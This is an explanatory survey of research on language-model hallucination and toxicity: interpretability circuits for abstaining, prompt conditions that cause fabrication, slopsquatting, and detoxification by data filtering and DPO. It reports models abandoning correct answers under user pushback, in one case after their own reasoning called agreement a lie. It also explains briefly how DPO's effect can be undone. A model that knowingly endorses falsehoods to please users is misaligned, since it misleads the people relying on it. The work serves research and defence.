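The measurement takes place before the model writes anything. At that point every token has a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The researchers collected the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin as:

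Δ = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

A margin of zero or more favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its strongest answering token was about 26 times as probable as its strongest abstaining token (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply.

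Each attention head and MLP sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is also a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Each *v* is the contribution of one head or sublayer, positive if it pushes toward answering and negative if it pushes toward abstaining. κ is the part that does not come from these components. The split is exact only if the final rescaling of the residual stream stays fixed.

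To find which components matter, the researchers gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. They classified components as commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite pressure to open. Gates that followed the pressure in both runs belonged to components with little effect on the decision.

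Nguyen and colleagues call the components that resisted the pressure the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%), and about a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.811, meaning that in a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

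The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier in the network. The first 60% to 70% of the layers contained more than twice as many of them as abstention-promoting ones, and the totals became nearly equal only by the end. On unanswerable questions, the margin rose over the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model went on to abstain. It then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but kept rising for a while if it answered. The researchers conclude that early components build up a tendency to answer and later ones correct it too little.

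To test this, they multiplied each group's output by up to three. The table gives average results on held-out questions, and its last row covers a separate program described below.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
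| Decision by a program trained on the circuit | about 24% | 12.7% |

In the first row, the models declined answerable questions slightly more often than they answered unanswerable ones. A stronger late correction made them decline answerable questions more often. Whether or not the correction was also too weak, the problem was at least partly that it did not distinguish well enough between the two kinds of question.

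The names of the two groups may also be misleading. Ablating the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but it turned abstentions into answers far more often than answers into abstentions (31.7% against 3.4%). It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. The gating method may explain this, because it sorts components by how their contributions differ between the two kinds of question. A component that pushes toward abstaining only on unanswerable questions would keep its gate open and count as "commitment-promoting". Removing it would make the model answer more of those questions.

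The separate program is a small neural network that reads the contributions of the circuit's components and decides whether the model should answer. It made the right decision on 81.4% of the questions, 12.2 percentage points more than using the sign of the margin alone. It can do better because adding up the contributions loses information. For example, +5 and −5 have the same sum as +1 and −1. On two collections of questions that were not in its training data, its average gain was 6.9 points.

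Most of the 12.2-point gain came from answering questions that the model would have wrongly declined. The reported averages imply that half the test questions were answerable, so the program still let through about 24% of the unanswerable ones, down from 29.6%.

The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about a stranger's birthday has an answer even if the model has never encountered it, so a sign that a question is unanswerable may not help with this kind of hallucination.

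### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP sublayer. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model TriviaQA questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. While the model wrote its answers, they measured how large each neuron's contribution was relative to the whole sublayer's output. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible.

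The classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. On new TriviaQA answers, half of them wrong, it was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, such as who makes a made-up medicine, its accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than both chance and the random neurons.

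Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers link the neurons to "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. The classifiers also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, which suggests that the pattern begins in pretraining, even if later scoring rewards guesses.

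*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, two small open models. In Gemma, nine neurons out of 348,160 predicted TriviaQA errors with an AUROC of 0.81. Prediction was better on biomedical questions (0.97) and much worse on a set of real web searches (0.63).

Changing the neurons had little effect. Silencing them lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so these figures cannot show whether the model hallucinated less.

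Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues identified in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected, and none was selected for all three sets. When a classifier is limited to a few neurons, it picks one from a correlated group almost arbitrarily. The selected neurons do predict hallucination, but this does not show that hallucination has a particular location in the network.

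The labels in such studies can also combine different failures. A model may always get a question wrong because it never encountered the fact, learned a common misconception, or confuses two people. A classifier trained on all of these failures may do well on average but miss one kind entirely.

### Reading an error before it appears

In some cases, a probe can predict a hallucination before the model writes its first token. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent, a program that uses a language model to operate websites. The agent ran on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, and choosing an action that was not on the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax,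 it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated.

A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering worked at a later position, where the model was about to specify the page element. It corrected up to 85% of the hallucinated actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. At those rates, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

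The pattern the probe had learned was partly about the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues rewrote the action list from JSON, a data format, into a numbered list, both the probe's predictions and the steering became much less effective.

The researchers also could not trace the error to a few components. Their best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP sublayers corrected only 8.9% of the hallucinated actions. So a probe can predict an error, and steering can often prevent it, even when no one knows how the network produces it.

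### Errors that leave no sign

Errors that draw on real knowledge are the hardest to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know? (2025)* distinguishes errors made with little knowledge of the subject from errors based on learned associations with it. When a model makes the second kind, its internal states overlap with those for correct answers, because it recalls information in much the same way. Detectors based on internal states had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors in a LLaMA model, so the worst were no better than guessing. A probe that mainly measures whether the model recalled something about a person does not show whether it recalled the right information.

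A model can also encode the correct answer internally but fail to give it in a reply. *Inside-Out (2025)* describes cases in which a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produces it in 1,000 attempts. In these cases, sampling more replies would not reveal that the model has the fact.

Commercial models, too, make errors that missing knowledge does not explain. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which was true of only one of them. The models chose the wrong scientist on 2.5% to 37.2% of the 2,925 questions, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The study did not examine the models' internals,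 so it does not show whether a probe could have detected these errors in advance.

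## Which prompts lead models to make things up?

Models can make things up when a prompt asks for a fact they lack, contains a falsehood, gives them no room to express doubt, or rejects a correct answer. A model that answers a plain question correctly may therefore invent something when the same question is asked in another form.

Traffic lights are a harmless example. Many detect waiting cars with a loop of wire under the road that responds to metal, but some people believe the lights weigh them. The prompts and replies in this table are invented.

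| Prompt | What is different | A possible false reply |
|---|---|---|
| How do traffic lights detect waiting cars? | Nothing (neutral question) | Unlikely |
| How heavy must a car be to trigger the weight sensor at a traffic light? | False premise | "About 400 kg" |
| Which British town installed the first wire loop, and when? Answer in one line and cite a source. | Obscure fact, with demands for brevity and a source | A town, a year and an article that does not exist |
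| Use this leaflet to explain how the sensor works. (The leaflet wrongly describes a weight sensor.) | Falsehood in the supplied material | An account of how the road weighs cars |
| I'm pretty sure they weigh the car. (The user sends this after a correct answer.) | Pushback | "You're right, I apologise" |

Only the question about the first town requires a fact that a model is likely to lack. With the other variants, the model may have the right information but still answer falsely, because the prompt makes text about weight more likely.

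### Obscure subjects and invented references

Models often invent details about people, works and products that appeared rarely or never in their training text. References are especially easy to invent because a model can learn their usual form (surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers) from millions of examples without learning which papers exist on a particular subject.

In 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews about three psychiatric conditions. According to Mallett (2025), in *Study*, the reviews contained 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had errors such as a wrong date or page number. Invented references and real ones with errors together made up more than half of the total, and Mallett's headline describes them all as fabricated.

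Linardon and colleagues found that the model invented 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Depression has by far the largest research literature of the three, so the model had seen many more real papers about it.

An invented reference can have a working link. More than 94% of the invented references came with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and 64% of those DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated topic. To check a reference, a reader has to open the linked paper and compare its title with the one cited.

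Obscure facts still cause false answers in late 2026, though the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience differ greatly between models.

### False premises and questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct direct answer, however much a model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give their dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out.

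The benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with missing details or false premises, questions nobody can yet answer, matters of opinion, unclear requests and questions about facts that may have changed since training. A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by asking for the dog's weight or pointing out a false premise. A small language model judged the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

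The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, did well on questions with no known answer but struggled with most other kinds. Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often when they should have.

Reasoning training made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some gave a definite final answer even though their chain of thought had expressed uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further. This is consistent with right-or-wrong rewards discouraging abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with reinforcement learning may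 add conditions the user never stated and then answer with high confidence.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) explains such errors as answers to a different question. A model that gives 400 kg as the weight that triggers a traffic light has answered a question about a world in which traffic lights weigh cars. Its answer may be consistent and confident within that world, which makes the error hard to catch with a filter that measures only uncertainty. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) supports this, finding that in open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, recognising unanswerable questions requires a different internal signal from recognising wrong answers.

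*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but that their replies often don't indicate when it isn't.

Questions with simple false premises now mislead leading models much less often than they used to. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) put 100 such questions to four commercial models in *SPINE*. In its first reply, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to give the correct position on only 2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 8%. The chat and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, each failed on 37%. The questions come from a collection published in 2022, so some may have been in the models' training data, and newer false premises could be harder.

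### Demands for a short or confident answer

Correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. A correct reply to the question about the weight sensor has to explain that there is no such sensor and what the lights use instead, while an invented answer can be just a number. Asking for a short answer therefore favours the invented one.

In 2025, the French company Giskard found with its Phare benchmark that instructions to be concise made most of the tested models less reliable, and in the worst cases cut their resistance to hallucination by 20%. Such instructions are common in system prompts because short replies are cheaper and faster, so an operator can increase hallucination without mentioning accuracy. Models were also up to 15% less likely to correct a false claim when the user stated it very confidently.

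Prompts that demand a confident answer can also lead models to make things up. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions in five groups of ten. GPT-4o-mini invented answers to five of the ten unanswerable questions that came with a demand for a confident reply. Judging by the overall figures, it did so for only one of the ten unanswerable questions without that demand. The two groups were very small and contained different questions, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the effect.

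### Falsehoods in the supplied material

Users often paste in a document and ask the model to work from it. Post-training encourages models to rely on such documents. This is usually what the user wants, but the model may then treat an error in the document as fact and add further details to it.

Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 invented medical cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease that does not exist. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it accepted or elaborated on the false detail, which happened in 66% of cases on average. Instructing the models to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, as one would expect if accepting the detail is already the most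 likely reply.

A reply that repeats a made-up medical test from the source document is faithful to that document, but it counts as a hallucination when judged against real-world facts. A doctor who mistypes the name of a test needs the reply to be judged against real-world facts, because a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

Documents can also contradict each other. When Hintsanen gave GPT-4o-mini two sources with different answers, the model picked one and presented it as the answer in all ten cases. Hintsanen then added a filter that sampled several replies, compared them with each other and with the sources, and blocked answers with little support. The filter still let through seven of the ten, because the model gave the same answer each time and one of the documents supported it. Checking whether a model gives consistent answers therefore does little to catch a falsehood that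 came from the prompt.

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024, but in a November 2026 study of climate questions, current models still gave way to users who presented fabricated evidence.

### Pushback from the user

In that study, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) instead gives this figure as the share of models that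 changed their answers.

The models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, but repeated challenges lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026).

Putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. One cause is preference training, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

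Whether a model gives in to pressure from a user depends heavily on the question. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with reasoning switched off. After the model answered a question, the user insisted three times on a particular false or unsupported answer. The table shows how often the model's last reply endorsed that answer.

| Question | Endorsed the user's answer |
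|---|---|
| Well-established fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Exact value of something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Logic puzzle where at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |

The puzzles came in pairs with the same clues but different questions, so the difference in results within a pair reflects how hard the user's answer was to check. Models endorsed the user's answer in 48% of conversations when checking it required 12 or 16 clues. They gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not reliably solve, but in only 3.5% of those about hard puzzles they could. In most of these errors, therefore, the model adopted the user's answer because it had no reliable answer of its own, rather than abandoning a correct one.

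Longer reasoning removed the problem on these puzzles for the only two models tested at maximum reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.2% to zero and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 12.5% to zero, because both models could now solve nearly all of the puzzles.

Differences in questions and scoring may explain why Yang and colleagues reported a figure of 1.3% for established facts while the climate study found a large drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues used common knowledge in science and civics, while some of the climate questions may have been less familiar. They also counted only replies that endorsed the user's answer, whereas accuracy could also fall when replies become vague. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers some further reassurance, as it found that three open models did not start treating both sides as equally credible when users expressed scepticism about settled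 science.

A persistent user can get a model to abandon even a well-supported answer. Tang and colleagues tested models on false premises by having a second language model play a mistaken user who never conceded and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of questions on which the tested model had asserted the false premise as fact at least once, or had not taken the correct position in its first reply.

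| Model | First reply missed the correct position | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the replies, including its own. A person who checked 50 of the verdicts on false premises agreed with 86% of them. The simulated user was unusually persistent, but the rates were already high by turn 5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fixed script of four follow-up messages produced failures on 20% of the questions, compared with 50% for the adaptive user over the same number of turns.

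In one of these conversations, about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held this position until turn 12, when it agreed that they measure weight. Its chain of thought for that turn described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. For the three commercial models whose reasoning was available, the chain of thought still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the failures on false premises. These failures are a different problem from the hard puzzles, and more reasoning alone may not solve it.

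The two studies had different results for emotional appeals. Yang and colleagues found them no more effective than repeating the claim. Tang and colleagues found that the model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional messages, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds. But their simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation, so it may have used emotional messages when the model was already close to giving way. Yang and colleagues used the same messages in every conversation of a given type, so their comparison is cleaner, though their fixed messages may have been less persuasive.

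In Yang and colleagues' study, 84% of the final endorsements first appeared right after the user's first push. Yang and colleagues advise users to ask neutrally and leave out the answer they favour. For example, "Do traffic lights detect weight, metal or something else?" is safer than "It's weight, isn't it?"

### Recent events

A model's training text ends at a certain date, so the model may present outdated information as current. Many chatbots now search the web to avoid this, but then they can repeat falsehoods they find there. A false web page in the search results has much the same effect as a falsehood in a document the user provides.

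NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% of replies to zero as the chatbots gained web search. These figures imply that the share of replies correcting the claims also rose, from 51% to 65%.

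In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims at a rate of 10%, Gemini at 17%, ChatGPT at 40% and Perplexity at 46% (Euronews, 2025). Perplexity had repeated none a year earlier. Because NewsGuard chooses questions about known falsehoods, these rates do not apply to ordinary questions about the news.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online. One chatbot described an AI-generated picture involving the airline Ryanair as real. Some errors persisted after Full Fact had published a correction.

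Full Fact's broader test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had more encouraging results. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country. Users asking about benefits or voting rules should therefore state the place and date, and check that the chatbot's source is up to date.

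### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *SECA* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, presents a program that searches for such rewordings automatically. It repeatedly rephrases a multiple-choice question, discards versions that change the meaning or sound unnatural, and keeps those that make a wrong answer more likely. The rewordings it found caused errors in both open and commercial models.

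A search can find an error that ordinary users rarely see. Suppose a model answers 98% of reasonable rewordings correctly and its errors are independent. A search through 100 rewordings would find at least one error about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The method is useful for finding weak points before release, but its success rate is a poor measure of how often people get wrong answers.

Translating a question can also make models' answers less accurate, even when the meaning stays the same. In the UNESCO study, models averaged 88.6% accuracy on climate questions in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was nearly twice that in English (21.7% against 11.4%). The researchers attribute the gap to the amount and quality of training text in each language.

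### Invented software packages

Invented names can become a security risk when a program acts on them. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python. When a model writes code, it may include a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

The installation then usually fails. But on most registries, anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker publishes harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, people who follow a model's suggestion will install it. This attack is known as slopsquatting.

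Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked every package name. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

The researchers took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. This repetition helps attackers, because a name that appears only once is unlikely to reach another victim.

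The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so its rates may not apply to current models. *Importing Phantoms*, a 2025 study by Krishna and colleagues, found that models with higher scores on a coding test tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. But coding agents now install packages themselves, so a person may not see a package's name before the code runs.

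Checking that a package exists is not enough, since an attacker may already have registered the name. Organisations can allow only approved packages at fixed versions. For a new package, a person or a separate program can check who published it, how old it is and whether established projects use it. Running an agent in an isolated environment without passwords or access keys limits the damage a harmful package can do.

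### Instructions to admit uncertainty

Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can greatly reduce hallucination. In Hintsanen's test of 50 questions, such an instruction cut the rate of invented answers from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to zero for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The instruction also worked when the user demanded a confident reply.

The instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate of needless abstention could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but they do not think such a prompt fixes the models' underlying difficulty with reasoning about uncertainty.

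A model can abstain more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain. Moon found this in small open models when testing stated confidence thresholds. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in leading models. They wrote two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong answer. Both included the option "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

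When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of these questions, and two Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose rates each rose by about 11 points.

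ChatGPT 5.6 Terra therefore chose a wrong option at least 89% of the time when every option was wrong. ChatGPT Astra did so only about 26% of the time, but it also did not answer many questions that had a correct option. Wilcox and colleagues count every such abstention as false. That may be too strict, because the questions are about specific findings from individual papers, and abstaining is reasonable when a model has not learned the finding, even if the correct answer is listed.

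## Where does toxic output come from?

Language models learn abusive language from the human-written text they are trained on. A model that predicts this text well must also predict the insults and threats in it. Post-training makes abusive replies rare, but in the models researchers have been able to examine, it leaves much of the ability to produce them in place.

### Toxic text in the training data

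In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label three million web pages, a million from each of three collections used for pretraining. It marked 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, which come from an archive of the web, as toxic. The figures for FineWeb and C4, two filtered collections built from Common Crawl, were 3.9% and 2.1%.

These figures include guides to fraud, medical disinformation and sexual content as well as abuse. Sexual content alone accounts for 2.2 of the 4.1 percentage points in Common Crawl. The labels are also imperfect. On an expert-labelled test set, the method found 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and 73% of its flags for this were correct. Still, 1% of a trillion-token collection is ten billion tokens.

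Adult sites and online communities have the highest share of toxic text, according to *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which analysed more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that the books in one popular collection were more profane and toxic than the collection's other sources, but also scored well on text quality. A filter that keeps only well-written text will therefore keep much of the toxic text too.

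A base model continues a text the way similar texts continue in its training data. If angry forum posts in that data often continue with an insult, the model gives insults a high probability after the start of an angry post. Gehman and colleagues found that further training on clean text made older base models less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but a toxic prompt could still trigger it.

### Tracing toxic replies to their sources

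To find out which training text causes toxic replies, one could retrain the model many times, leaving out a different document each time, but this would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of text x on reply q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ g_x

Here g_x is the direction to move the model's parameters to make the training text x more likely, and g_q is the corresponding direction for the toxic reply q. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model's predictions on the training data are to each parameter. A large positive result means giving x more weight in training would make q more likely.

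In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied small open models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples that most influenced a set of toxic replies, and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

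One problem was that the highest-scoring documents were full of harmless tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks. The researchers therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on non-toxic replies. They selected up to 2% of all tokens this way and changed the training objective for them:

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of log p over selected tokens)

Training lowers the loss, so it makes ordinary tokens more likely and the selected ones less likely. The table compares this method with others on Pythia-1B, a small open model with one billion parameters. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

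| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 45% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 36% | 18.6 |
| Preference training after pretraining | 43% | 19.1 |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |

For the third row, the researchers used a strict cut-off and replaced the removed documents with clean ones, yet more than a third of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Some of the toxicity must therefore come from text that the classifier did not flag, such as a few harsh words in a long article or an insult without offensive vocabulary.

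The last row doesn't show that 2% of the tokens caused nine-tenths of the toxicity, because penalising a token cancels its effect and also trains the model to avoid similar text. The same classifier, Detoxify, both chose the toxic examples and scored the results. When Coalson and colleagues instead used a classifier designed for implicit toxicity, the toxicity probability fell from 56% to 23%, a large improvement but a smaller one.

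### The dispute over filtering

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three methods: blocking listed web addresses, removing documents that contain listed words, and using a toxicity classifier. All three can remove harmless text. A word list removes an article that discusses a slur, and blocking pornography also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ and African American English text.

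Filtering also makes models worse at some tasks. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity. Removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.5 left 76% of C4 and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.0%. A cut-off of 0.3 left 61% and lowered it by 2.7%.

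Having less training text could explain part of that loss, but probably not all of it. A filter that removed low-quality text left 73% of the data and still raised average performance by 1.2%. It also made toxic output more common.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued that adding toxic text to the training data can make the finished model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the training data for some versions, up to 25% of the total. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100, on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts.

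| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on worked examples | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without further treatment, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the clean model. With each of the four methods, it was less toxic than the clean model and predicted ordinary text almost as well. Stronger steering lowered toxicity scores even further, but it damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, so those results are harder to compare.

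Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A network has to represent more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a unit vector, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as it became more common in the training data. If toxicity is rare in the data, steering away from it may also disturb unrelated concepts. The evidence for this in Olmo-1B is weaker, since probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the version with 25% 4chan data.

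The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, and the best share may differ for a larger model. Adding toxic text also makes a developer rely more on the later treatment, because the model with 4chan data is more dangerous if someone removes that treatment. Deliberate attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time with the 4chan data and 46% without it, but with 200 prompts that difference could be due to chance.

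The penalty method of Coalson and colleagues suppresses toxic text from the start, but a model trained with it still processes that text and learns to avoid it. The researchers found a direction in the final layer of their treated model that seemed to suppress toxicity. When they steered the model in the opposite direction, every prompt produced at least one toxic continuation. This model, too, had apparently learned what toxic text looks like, which fits the view that such knowledge can help to prevent abuse.

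### What preference training changes

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a model's toxic components when a developer trains it to prefer non-toxic text. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small open model from 2019, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

An MLP sublayer's output is a sum over its neurons:

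MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the residual stream, multiplied by m, which is how active the neuron is for the current text. Some of these lists make swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the score to 0.208 without removing the toxic neurons, whose weights barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated these neurons less. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, making them easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text equally well.

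Later work supports the claim that the ability remains, but disputes the role of those neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took each model before DPO and set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to the level measured after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

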